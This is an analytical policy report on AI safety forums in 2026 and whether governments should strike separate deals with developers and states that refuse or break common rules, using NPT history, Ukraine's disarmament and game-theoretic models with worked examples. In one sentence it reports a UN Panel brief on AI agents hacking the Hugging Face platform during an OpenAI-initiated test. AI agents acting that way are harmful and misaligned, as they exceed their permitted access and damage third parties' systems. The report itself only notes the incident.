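# Direct Engagement with Non-Compliant AI Developers alongside Multilateral Safety Forums

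## Safety forums, non-compliant parties and direct talks

Governments and companies discuss common safety rules for advanced AI in multilateral forums, including a United Nations dialogue, a series of international summits and a network of public testing institutes. Some developers of advanced AI, and some of the states where they are based, stay out of these forums. Others join but don't keep their commitments. A government worried about one such party can leave the matter to the forum, or it can also talk to that party directly and offer it separate terms.

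Direct talks could get a developer that the forum cannot reach to accept the common rules. They could also lead other parties to expect a better offer if they refuse, or create so many exceptions that the rules constrain nobody. AI diplomacy is too new to show whether direct talks help or harm, so much of the evidence comes from older arms negotiations and talks to end civil wars.

### Forums, direct engagement and the two tracks

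"Forum" here means a standing multilateral body, summit series, network or agreement in which many parties discuss or accept common AI safety rules. This includes meetings that produce only a statement as well as the European Union's legislation. "Direct engagement" means talks or a deal, outside the forum, between one government or a small group of governments and one non-compliant party. For example, it would be direct engagement if a government offered advanced chips to a foreign AI company that had refused or broken the forum's rules, in return for pre-release testing of its models.

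The political scientists Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, distinguish multilateral agreements, which put general obligations on many states, from bilateral ones, which put obligations only on particular states. Many international regimes contain both. Their example is nuclear non-proliferation, which combines a multilateral treaty with security guarantees to individual countries, mostly from the United States.

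"Dual-track diplomacy" here means direct engagement alongside a multilateral forum. Elsewhere the phrase often means talks combined with pressure, as when the powers negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme kept sanctions in place during the talks. A government can talk directly to a holdout alongside a forum without threatening the holdout, and it can combine talks with sanctions where no forum exists.

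The New Delhi summit of February 2026 involved both bilateral and multilateral diplomacy in a single week. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), the United States signed a bilateral AI declaration with India, the host, as well as the summit's main statement. It had refused to sign the previous summit's statement a year earlier. The head of the US delegation said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It is unknown whether the declaration with India helped persuade the United States to sign the main statement.

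### Holdouts and violators, states and companies

A non-compliant party is a state or company that either never accepted the forum's rules (a holdout) or accepted them and broke them (a violator). In direct talks, the other side has reason to ask for more proof from a violator than from a holdout, because the violator is offering to replace a promise it has already broken, while the holdout is negotiating its first.

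The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit. Both then signed in New Delhi, according to The Indian Express' *India AI Impact Summit*. A party that holds out from one text may therefore sign a different one.

One of the clearest early cases of a possible violation by companies dates from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. "Violator" may be a strong word for companies that were late on a voluntary promise. State violators are harder to find, mainly because states have accepted few AI commitments specific enough to break.

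States can also make broader commitments than companies, because a state can bind the companies on its territory by law, while a company can promise only for itself and its government may override it. A company and its government can also take different positions on a forum. American developers, for example, have signed international safety pledges while their government rejects global governance. A government that wants to change one company's conduct therefore has to decide whether to approach the company, its home state or both.

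### The forums in late 2026

The widest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which works alongside an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote that August, provides the basis for both. The Dialogue meets annually for up to two days of discussion. Under the resolution, the Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Neither can order a state or company to do anything, and the resolution provides for no inspections or penalties.

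The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes all 193 UN member states sitting at one table, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. The United States took part at working level, through an adviser from the White House science office. The co-chairs observed four areas of emerging convergence. The first two listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* are AI's promise for development and the divides between countries in infrastructure, computing power and skills. There was less agreement on the question that matters most for common rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs as noting that views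 still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

The Panel's influence depends on whether governments believe it. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the main difficulty it described is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Tanner and colleagues report that the Panel's co-chairs nonetheless declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its work. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy against scientific credibility.

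The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Its second session will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair it. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas. The result will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. At that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue.

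Some governments want much more than this. In September 2026 the Panel published a brief on AI agents that had hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test initiated by OpenAI. On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the UN Secretary-General welcomed the declaration and noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. No existing AI forum has all three powers.

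The AI summit series is a separate process with a different host each time, and has moved from Bletchley Park to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, with the trustworthy and safe use of AI as one of its two priorities, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

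The New Delhi declaration is an example of what summits produce. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, opens with the principle of welfare and happiness for all. It contains no concrete commitment to regulate AI. Its safety provisions include a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical resources, benchmarks and good practice that countries may adapt or ignore. By 24 February 2026, 91 countries and international organisations had backed the declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Companies also made two voluntary commitments at the summit. One, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, is to generate evidence about AI's effect on jobs and productivity, which has little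 to do with dangerous capabilities.

The technical forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya; China is not a member. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice in evaluation (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guidance can improve how institutes test models, but it does not give them the right to test any model.

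The change of name was part of a wider shift. The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that renaming as a pivot away from "safety" under the Trump administration. A new name suggests which reasons for joint work the members can still agree on, but it doesn't necessarily mean weaker testing.

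The parties to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are companies rather than states. Sixteen signed on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the Seoul summit, including firms from China, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. According to the UK government's announcement, they promised accountable governance and public transparency about their approach to safety, and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). As written, the promise not to deploy goes further than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, and Chinese developers have made it even though their government is not a member of the network of institutes.

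The European Union's AI Act is binding law and provides for fines. It applies to companies that put covered systems on the EU market, including those from outside the EU. Its obligations take effect in stages, and lawmakers can change the dates. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months, while the transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

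China and the United States are also forming their own groups. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. No Western state takes part, and participants in a policy dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments. The American initiative, Pax Silica, is a non-binding arrangement on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, with 24 signatories after its June summit. Neither has much to do with safety rules so far, but they matter because a state that dislikes one forum's terms can increasingly turn to another.

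### Non-compliance without penalties

Critics can point out that a company has broken the Seoul commitments, but no tribunal can rule on it. The promise not to deploy depends on whether the company has "sufficiently mitigated" a risk, and the company judges this first. Two developers could therefore release equally dangerous models and both claim to have kept the commitment. Under the AI Act, a public authority decides whether a company has complied, the company can contest the decision in court, and it may be fined.

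Who counts as a holdout also changes. Any developer can decline to sign the Seoul commitments. The AI Act applies whether or not a developer agrees to it, and a developer can avoid its duties only by keeping covered systems off the EU market. The EU's dealings with particular companies therefore differ from an invitation to join a pledge. The Act places no obligations on states outside the EU. The UN Dialogue has only procedural rules, so a government can hardly be in breach of it, but it can stay away or attend and object.

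Most AI forums have no penalties, and parties that stay out lose little access or reputation and face little punishment. A government that opens talks with a holdout therefore cannot threaten it with the forum's sanctions. It has to bring its own inducements and threats, such as market access, chips or public contracts. Likewise, no forum can compel either side in the direct AI dialogue between the United States and China.

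### Four measures of a forum's strength

A forum's strength depends on at least four things: its membership, its members' compliance, the depth of its rules and its authority to verify. A direct deal can improve one of these and damage another.

Membership is the easiest measure to count, but it can be misleading. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN Panel's report, roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. For risks from the most advanced systems, one of these two states joining matters more than several dozen countries with no frontier developer joining.

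The announcement of a direct deal does not show whether a developer will comply with it. All four developers at Bletchley had agreed to testing before release, but by Politico's count only one had given access for it about six months later.

An agreement's depth is how far its rules require parties to go beyond what they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements tend to have fewer members. Thompson and Verdier summarise earlier research finding that wide participation makes enforcement difficult unless the agreement is shallow enough to suit the most reluctant states. The New Delhi declaration, which the United States signed, fits this pattern. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the US signature as evidence that the declaration asked nothing of AI companies, Free Malaysia Today reported. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for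 AI safety, viewed the declaration more favourably and thought countries should build binding law on it. A shallow agreement with wide membership is worth having if its members later deepen it, but so far the summit declarations have not led to binding rules.

Authority to verify means the power to check what a party does instead of taking its word. It includes access to models, records and staff, and a way for other members to learn the result. The voluntary forums have none of this. Some national bodies do get access. CAISI, an American agency, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment. But each agreement is between CAISI and one company, so a forum benefits only if CAISI shares what it finds.

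Judging a direct deal also requires an estimate of what would have happened to the forum without it. A summit can gain signatures because its hosts weakened the text, even if private talks contributed nothing. The UN Dialogue could lapse after the 2027 review because member states lost interest, and a bilateral deal signed that spring would then look like the cause whether or not it had done any harm.

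## How tailored deals can widen a common agreement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 offers the same terms to every state without nuclear weapons. To get some of these states to sign, the United States and the Soviet Union also promised protection or made threats. Verdier (2008) argues in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that these separate deals strengthened the treaty by bringing in states that its standard terms could not attract. If he is right, a government that talks directly to a non-compliant AI developer may be helping a safety forum widen its agreement.

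### One offer or many

In Verdier's account of regimes, the founder is the state or group of states that wants a rule, and it gets other states to comply by offering them benefits in return. It can make one offer to all of them, which takes a single negotiation. But that offer has to satisfy the most reluctant state the founder wants to include, so every other state gets more than the minimum it would have accepted. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the "member surplus". The founder can instead make a separate deal with each state and give it only what it needs to comply. This removes the surplus, but the founder then has to negotiate and maintain many deals.

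Unless negotiating costs are very low or very high, the founder does best to combine the two methods and leave some states out. States with low compliance costs join on the treaty's terms alone. Verdier's examples include Mexico, Senegal and Morocco, which were at peace with their neighbours and ratified early in return for access to nuclear fuel for peaceful uses such as research.

States that would find joining moderately burdensome need a further benefit on top of the treaty. Norway ruled out nuclear weapons once it had NATO's protection, whereas Sweden, outside the alliance, kept a weapons programme until 1972. The founder offers nothing extra to the states that would find joining most burdensome, and penalises them for staying out. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, and North Korea signed it but later withdrew.

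In the 1970s, the United States made tailored deals with South Korea and Taiwan, both of which it already protected. South Korea had announced that it would buy a French plant for separating plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from spent reactor fuel. The United States blocked the purchase by threatening to stop deliveries of fuel and equipment to an American reactor under construction there and promising to maintain its military presence. Verdier reports a similar episode in Taiwan in 1975–76. The NPT's members could not have collectively made South Korea the same offer, because the offer depended on an American reactor and American troops.

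### The price of joining and the penalty for cheating

Verdier's model starts with two rival states, each deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building them costs c. If only one state builds them, it gains an advantage worth z and its rival loses z. If both build them, the advantages cancel out and each state is worse off by c. As long as z is larger than c, a state is therefore better off by z − c if it builds, whatever its rival does. Both states would prefer that neither had the weapons, but each has a reason to build them, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

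The founder can change the calculation with three incentives:

- a, a payment to a state that joins, which it keeps unless it is caught cheating;
- d, a penalty for refusing to join;
- s, a penalty for a member caught cheating.

The last symbol, q, is the probability that cheating goes undetected.

A state that joins and complies gives up z − c and receives a. A state that refuses keeps z − c but suffers d. It will therefore join if a is at least z − c − d, and a founder that doesn't want to overpay offers exactly that:

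a = z − c − d

The payment "a" need not be money. In the NPT it includes access to civilian nuclear technology, and for some states a superpower's protection.

A state might also join and then cheat. A member that secretly builds weapons still gains z − c. With probability q nobody notices, and it collects the payment as well. With probability 1 − q it is caught, loses the payment and suffers s. For compliance to be at least as attractive as cheating, it must be true that:

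a ≥ (z − c) + qa − (1 − q)s

Substituting the value of a from the first equation and solving for the smallest sufficient penalty gives:

s = q(z − c)/(1 − q) + d

Suppose that z is 6, c is 1, d is 1 and a cheat has a 50% chance of escaping detection. The founder has to pay 4 and threaten a penalty of 6. If z is 8 instead, the payment rises to 6 and the penalty to 8. A more reluctant state needs a larger payment to join and a larger penalty to deter it from cheating, because it has more to gain from breaking the rule in secret. A founder that attracts reluctant states with generous payments but leaves its penalties unchanged may gain members that sign and then cheat.

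The penalty for cheating should rise with d, the penalty for staying out, because the founder can pay members less when outsiders suffer more. A cheat who is caught then has a smaller payment to lose, so the penalty for cheating has to make up the difference. Verdier explains the same result by arguing that harsher treatment of outsiders brings in states that would otherwise have refused to join, and that these states are harder to deter from cheating.

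The required penalty rises steeply as detection becomes less likely. If z is 6 and the chance of escaping detection rises from one half to nine-tenths, the penalty must rise from 6 to 46. The voluntary AI forums cannot inspect anyone, so the chance of escaping detection in them is probably near the higher figure. A government making a separate deal with an AI developer would need to include its own means of checking compliance, because few governments could credibly threaten penalties large enough to make up for weak detection.

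In Verdier's solution, a founder uses the payment and both penalties together only if a unit of payment costs it exactly as much as a unit of both threats combined. Verdier admits that this is a "knife-edge condition" and suggests that it reflects an unresolved debate about whether rewards or punishments work better.

### An example with ten states

An invented example shows how the founder chooses between a treaty and separate deals. Ten states have compliance costs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A treaty costs 3.5 to negotiate, as does each separate deal, and each state's compliance is worth 12 to the founder. To keep the sums simple, there are no penalties and the founder always detects cheating, so each state's price equals its compliance cost.

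| Design | States included | Payments | Negotiating costs | Total cost | Founder's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for all ten | 10 | 100 | 3.5 | 103.5 | 16.5 |
| Ten separate deals | 10 | 55 | 35 | 90 | 30 |
| Treaty for the first four, tailored deals for six | 10 | 61 | 24.5 | 85.5 | 34.5 |
| Treaty for the first four, tailored deals for four, two left out | 8 | 42 | 17.5 | 59.5 | 36.5 |
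| One treaty for the first six, four left out | 6 | 36 | 3.5 | 39.5 | 32.5 |

A treaty for all ten is the most expensive option, because every state receives the 10 that only the last one needs. Ten separate deals almost halve the payments but require ten negotiations. The cheapest way to include everyone is a treaty that pays 4 to each of the first four states, plus a tailored deal with each of the other six. Extending the treaty to the fifth state would add 9 in payments, since all five would then receive 5, while a separate deal with that state costs 8.5.

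The founder gains even more by leaving out the two most expensive states. The ninth would cost 12.5 (9 in payment and 3.5 in negotiation), but its compliance is worth only 12. The tenth would bring a larger loss. Leaving out both raises the net gain from 34.5 to 36.5.

The last row of the table shows the best result the founder could achieve with a treaty alone, which would include six states. Tailored deals widen the agreement to eight states and also leave the founder better off. However, the first four states would each receive only 4 when the founder can deal separately with the more reluctant ones, compared with 6 under the six-state treaty.

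The result also depends on how much each negotiation costs. If each one cost 6 instead of 3.5, the founder would do best with a single treaty for the first six states and no tailored deals. In this example, direct engagement adds members only if a negotiation costs less than half of what one state's compliance is worth.

### The evidence from NPT ratification

Verdier tested his argument on the record of which states ratified the NPT and when. His largest sample excludes the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. Of its 157 states, 151 ratified during the period he studied. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how different characteristics speed up or delay an event, in this case ratification.

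He tested four conjectures. The first, that states with dangerous rivals are more likely to stay out, held. States in an enduring rivalry, defined as at least six militarised disputes with the same opponent over twenty years, ratified at a rate 41% lower than similar states without one. The second, that states which can more easily afford nuclear weapons are more likely to stay out, also held. A one-standard-deviation increase in income per person lowered the rate of ratification by 35%, and the same increase in population lowered it by 23%.

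The most relevant result for tailored deals is that a formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate of ratification by 71%. An increase of one standard deviation in American aid raised it by only about 4%. The number of states that had already ratified made no noticeable difference, which suggests that growing membership did not by itself attract the remaining states.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the result on guarantees. First, the variables for security risks and guarantees became statistically significant only after Verdier separated out members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American states. Second, these states were slower to ratify even though they had a guarantee, and he has no ready explanation for this.

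The other reason is that many of the guarantees, including NATO's, were older than the NPT, so the superpowers can't have offered them in exchange for ratification. A state that already had a powerful protector may have had less use for its own bomb. This supports the idea that protection makes compliance easier, but it is weaker evidence that a new deal would persuade a holdout to join.

The third and fourth conjectures were about the founder's ability to punish outsiders and to detect cheating. Verdier tested both with a single variable for the years 1977 to 1991, when the main nuclear exporters had stopped coordinating their controls and international inspections were weak. The ratification rate in those years was half what it was before and after. This fits both conjectures, but one variable can't separate them from each other or from the effects of anything else that changed in the same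 years.

The wording of Verdier's third conjecture is also a problem, because it predicts that a founder will exclude more states when it loses a lot by punishing outsiders. According to the model, such a founder should admit more states, so that fewer remain to be punished.

Argentina, Brazil, Chile and South Africa joined the NPT in the 1990s, after the exporters had reunited and begun to tighten their controls. Verdier writes that none of them received incentives beyond those the treaty provided or implied. If so, a founder can also widen an agreement without tailored deals, by making the common penalties work. South Africa is a doubtful example, though, because in the same article he credits American bilateral diplomacy with an important role in its disarmament.

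### Investment, human rights, climate and trade

Thompson and Verdier extend the argument to other regimes. They expect the kind of agreement states choose to depend on negotiating costs and the member surplus, which is large when compliance costs vary widely between states and when each state's conduct has a large effect on others. A common treaty should dominate if only negotiating costs are high, and states should prefer separate deals if only the surplus is high. If both are high, Thompson and Verdier expect a mixture of the two, with more states left out.

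Foreign investment fits the second case. Most investment agreements follow a familiar template, which makes them easy to negotiate, and states have signed more than 2,700 bilateral treaties but no comprehensive multilateral one. Human rights fit the first case. Agreements are hard to negotiate, but abuses inside one country usually do little direct harm to others, so the founding states have not been willing to offer much in return for compliance. The resulting treaties are broad and shallow, and most have over 100 members.

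Climate agreements are difficult to negotiate but offer large shared gains. The closest parallel to direct engagement with holdouts comes from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gas emissions. Japan, Canada and Russia were reluctant to ratify it. The European Union agreed to let them count additional carbon sinks, such as forests that absorb carbon dioxide, towards their targets, and all three ratified. These tailored concessions widened the agreement, but the two largest emitters, China and the United States, never accepted binding targets under it.

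Trade also combines common rules with bilateral deals, but it fits the theory less well. The theory predicts that many states will stay out, but more than three-quarters of states had joined by the end of the 1986–1994 trade negotiations. De Bièvre and van Ommeren (2021), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Institutional Choice*, instead explain the mixture in trade by what particular firms want from their governments.

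These four cases illustrate the theory but offer it only modest support, because Thompson and Verdier chose them and judged for themselves whether the costs in each were high or low. By the same criteria, advanced AI looks most like climate change. Rules for it are hard to negotiate and monitor, compliance costs vary greatly, and an accident in one country could harm many others. The theory would then predict a common agreement with many side deals and several important parties outside it.

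### Ukraine's disarmament

Ukraine is a well-documented case of a tailored deal that brought a reluctant state into a common agreement. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, more than Britain, France and China had combined. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) gives a detailed and generally favourable account of the negotiations, written by an American diplomat who worked on them.

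Ukraine had declared in 1990 that it would not have nuclear weapons. In May 1992 it signed the Lisbon Protocol, which committed it to join the NPT as soon as possible. It then took two and a half years to do so, while its government sought answers on four points:

- what would protect Ukraine once the weapons had gone;
- who would compensate it for the uranium in the warheads, which had commercial value as reactor fuel;
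- who would pay to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers;
- how, where and under what conditions the weapons would be eliminated.

Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had also inherited Soviet weapons, settled with Russia much more quickly than Ukraine did. Russia and Ukraine announced a deal of their own in September 1993, but it collapsed almost immediately. The United States, which had been talking to each side separately, then became more directly involved. According to Pifer, the Ukrainians welcomed this because they expected the Americans to help them get better terms.

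The three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in January 1994. Ukraine agreed to send all the strategic warheads to Russia. In return, it received fuel rods for its nuclear power stations, American money to dismantle the weapons, and security assurances. According to Euromaidan Press (2014), Washington's greater flexibility in releasing aid helped secure the Ukrainian parliament's approval of the NPT that November. Ukraine formally joined the treaty on 5 December 1994 and had transferred its last warhead by June 1996.

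This direct deal strengthened two wider agreements. It stopped the number of nuclear-armed states from rising just before a 1995 conference at which the Clinton administration wanted members to extend the NPT indefinitely. It also allowed START I, the 1991 treaty reducing American and Soviet strategic weapons, to take effect. Russia had refused to bring the treaty into force until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the NPT.

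The protection it offered Ukraine was the weakest part of the deal. In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it, but they did not promise to defend it. If another state attacked Ukraine or threatened it with nuclear weapons, they would seek UN Security Council action, which Russia can veto. If anyone questioned whether a party was keeping its commitments, the signatories would consult each other.

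Ukraine had asked for more. Diplomats quoted in 1994 press reports collected in WISE International's *NPT and East Europe* said that the Western powers could hardly give Ukraine a guarantee they had refused to Poland and Hungary. The Western powers also didn't want to look as if they had been "blackmailed by a nuclear threat". These governments were thinking about what other states would demand if Ukraine got a guarantee, whereas Verdier's model treats each deal as separate. Belarus and Kazakhstan received almost identical memoranda on the same day, so the security part of the deal was hardly tailored.

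Russia broke its assurances when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. As The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* pointed out after the annexation, Russia had not attacked any NATO member. That contrast suggests that Ukraine was right to distinguish a guarantee from an assurance, though it doesn't prove that a formal guarantee would have protected Ukraine, because NATO members differ from Ukraine in many other ways.

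The breach exposes a gap in Verdier's model, which assumes that the founder's promises are credible and penalizes only members that cheat. In Ukraine's case, one of the founders cheated. Ukraine had handed over its warheads within about two years, and it would have been very hard to get them back. It could also receive and use the fuel and dismantling aid within a limited period. But the promise to respect its borders had to be kept indefinitely, and Ukraine had little left to withhold if a signatory broke it.

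The deal still achieved its purpose for the NPT, since Ukraine joined and gave up its weapons. But it may make later negotiations harder, because a state asked to give up something it can't get back now has good reason to distrust written assurances. It could ask for a binding guarantee instead, or insist on disarming in stages as the other side delivers. Either would make future deals harder to reach. An AI developer that hands over details of its models in return for a promise of future market access would be in a similar position, because it could not take the information back.

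### Divided founders and hidden costs

Verdier and Thompson both treat the founders as a single actor, mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. This was close to true in Ukraine's case. Washington and Moscow both wanted the warheads moved to Russia, and Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, complained in April 1993 that they were jointly pressuring him, according to The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*. Coe and colleagues go further, arguing that widespread non-proliferation is possible only if the superpowers collude to coerce some states, and that this coercion would be too burdensome unless most other states complied voluntarily.

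The nuclear exporters were much less united. South Korea could plan to buy a plutonium plant because France was willing to sell one. From the late 1970s, the United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium supply, while France, Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build the sensitive plants other countries wanted. The exporters' group did not meet for thirteen years. The United States also relaxed its penalties when it had other priorities, and kept giving Pakistan full military aid until 1990 even though Pakistan had not signed the NPT.

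When founders compete like this, a holdout can refuse one founder's terms and get what it needs from another. It therefore loses less by staying out, and a founder must offer it more to join. This is a serious problem for AI because the two states best placed to act as founders, the United States and China, are building rival groups.

The model also assumes that the founder knows each state's compliance cost. If it doesn't, every state has a reason to claim the highest cost the founder is still willing to meet. In the example with ten states, each of the first eight would say its cost was 8. Eight separate deals would then cost 92, while a treaty paying 8 to everyone would cost only 67.5. The founder would do better still to return to the six-member treaty, with its net gain of 32.5. Hidden costs therefore remove the two members that tailored deals had added. Thompson and Verdier conclude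 that separate deals fail in this case and that a uniform treaty works better, because states sort themselves by accepting or refusing a fixed offer.

In practice, a founder usually knows something about states' compliance costs. Verdier's statistical test used public information on rivalries and incomes, which helped predict which states would hold out. But such information gives only a rough estimate of those costs, and a state can still bargain over what the founder doesn't know.

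Ukraine had private information of this kind. Soon after independence, its officials and missile officers discussed what it would take to keep a nuclear force. Many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service lives by the late 1990s, and building the infrastructure to maintain them would cost billions of dollars. The government never mentioned this review in public. Pifer suggests the government may have feared that doing so would weaken its bargaining position.

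If American negotiators had seen the review, they might have offered less. Keeping the weapons was expensive, but Ukraine was not bluffing about everything, because its fear of Russia turned out to be justified. A state can exaggerate some of what it would lose by complying and be honest about the rest, which makes it hard for the other side to decide how much of a demand to believe.

A party can also try to get better terms by suspending cooperation. In March 1992 Kravchuk stopped sending tactical nuclear weapons to Russia, saying he had no guarantee that the Russians were dismantling them. This may have been a real concern. The US Secretary of State hinted that American aid depended on Ukraine keeping its commitments, and the transfers resumed within a month. By then Ukraine had dropped its demand for international supervision, but the interruption had led Russia to let Ukrainians monitor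 the dismantling.

The founder's own behaviour can also affect what the other side demands. Washington focused so heavily on the warheads in 1992 and 1993 that Ukrainians doubted the Americans would stay interested once the weapons were gone. Pifer thinks this may have made the weapons seem a more valuable bargaining chip to some Ukrainians. The Clinton administration reviewed its policy in the spring of 1993 and also began to offer a broader partnership, which gave Ukraine something to gain from the relationship after it disarmed.

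## How paying outsiders can reward defection

Verdier's model treats each deal as separate, so a payment to one state has no effect on what the others do. In a real forum, members can see what outsiders receive, and they often have to help pay for it. Side payments can then reward defection in three ways:

- a member leaves, so that it receives payments instead of funding them;
- a holdout delays joining because it expects a better offer later;
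- a violator takes payment for a promise, breaks it, and then sells the same promise again.

### Why members leave

*Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) models how payments to outsiders affect membership in an agreement on cross-border pollution. All the countries in the model have the same kind of economy and suffer equally from each unit of pollution, wherever it comes from. They differ only in how much they would lose by staying out, for example through embarrassment at breaking a social norm or exclusion from a trade agreement. This loss rises with the number of members.

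Members choose the emissions that are best for the group, so each takes account of the damage it does to all the others. An outsider considers only the damage to itself and pollutes more. If C(n) is the welfare of a member when there are n members, and F(n) is the welfare of an outsider, the agreement is stable when:

C(n) ≥ F(n − 1) for every member

F(n) ≥ C(n + 1) for every outsider

No member would do better by leaving, and no outsider would do better by joining. A country that leaves saves the cost of cutting its emissions, but it bears the cost of staying out and suffers more pollution because the remaining members cut their own emissions less.

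Now suppose that the members also pay each outsider to cut its emissions. The payment equals the output the outsider gives up, minus its own benefit from the cut, so the outsider is exactly as well off as if it had refused the money and polluted freely. Such a payment can still give members a reason to leave.

But the members have to fund the payments, and a member that leaves no longer pays its share. Leaving also makes the group smaller, and a smaller group pays outsiders to make smaller cuts, which is a loss to the member that left. Hoel and Schneider show that the saving is likely to outweigh this loss when there are many members. In the version of the model they use for their calculations, it does so whenever there are more than two members and at least one outsider.

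An agreement that includes every country is an exception, because there are no outsiders to pay. A member that left would receive only enough to make it as well off as it would be free-riding without payments, so the payments give it no extra reason to leave. If full membership is stable without payments, it is also stable with them.

### An example with ten parties

In a hypothetical example, ten parties are deciding whether to follow a safety rule. Each party that complies loses 4 points and gives every party, itself included, 2 points. If all ten comply, each gains a net 16 points. But a party loses 4 points by complying and gets only 2 of them back from its own compliance, so it would be 2 points better off if it stopped.

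Without payments, a member therefore stays if its cost of staying out is at least 2, however many other members there are.

With payments, the n members give each of the 10 − n outsiders the 2 it needs to comply. A member that leaves starts to receive 2 and also stops paying its share of the bill. It stays only if its cost of staying out is at least:

2 + 2(10 − n)/n

| Members | Paid outsiders | Total bill | Bill per member | Cost of staying out needed to keep a member |
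|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 2.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 0.86 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

If one of eight members leaves, the total bill rises from 4 to 6, and the remaining seven have to share it. A member that was barely willing to stay now has a reason to leave too.

Suppose every party's cost of staying out is 2.3. A group of ten members would be stable with or without payments to outsiders. But if there were payments and three members left for some other reason, such as a change of government, each of the remaining seven would want to leave too, because a member of a group of seven stays only if its cost of staying out is at least 2.86. None of the three would want to return either, since an eighth member needs a cost of at least 2.5. Without payments, all three would have a reason to return.

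The paid outsiders still comply, so a fall in membership does not immediately make anyone less safe. Even two members could afford to pay the other eight parties, since each would pay 8 and still be 8 better off than with no agreement. A single member would lose 2 by paying all the others, so it would stop paying. In practice, governments would probably refuse to pay long before membership fell that far. If no member would pay more than 1, paying every outsider would take at least seven members.

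The example also assumes that outsiders accept the minimum payment of 2. If each received 3, a member of an agreement that includes everyone would remain only if the cost of staying out were at least 3. Overpaying outsiders can therefore break up even such an agreement.

### When payments increase total harm

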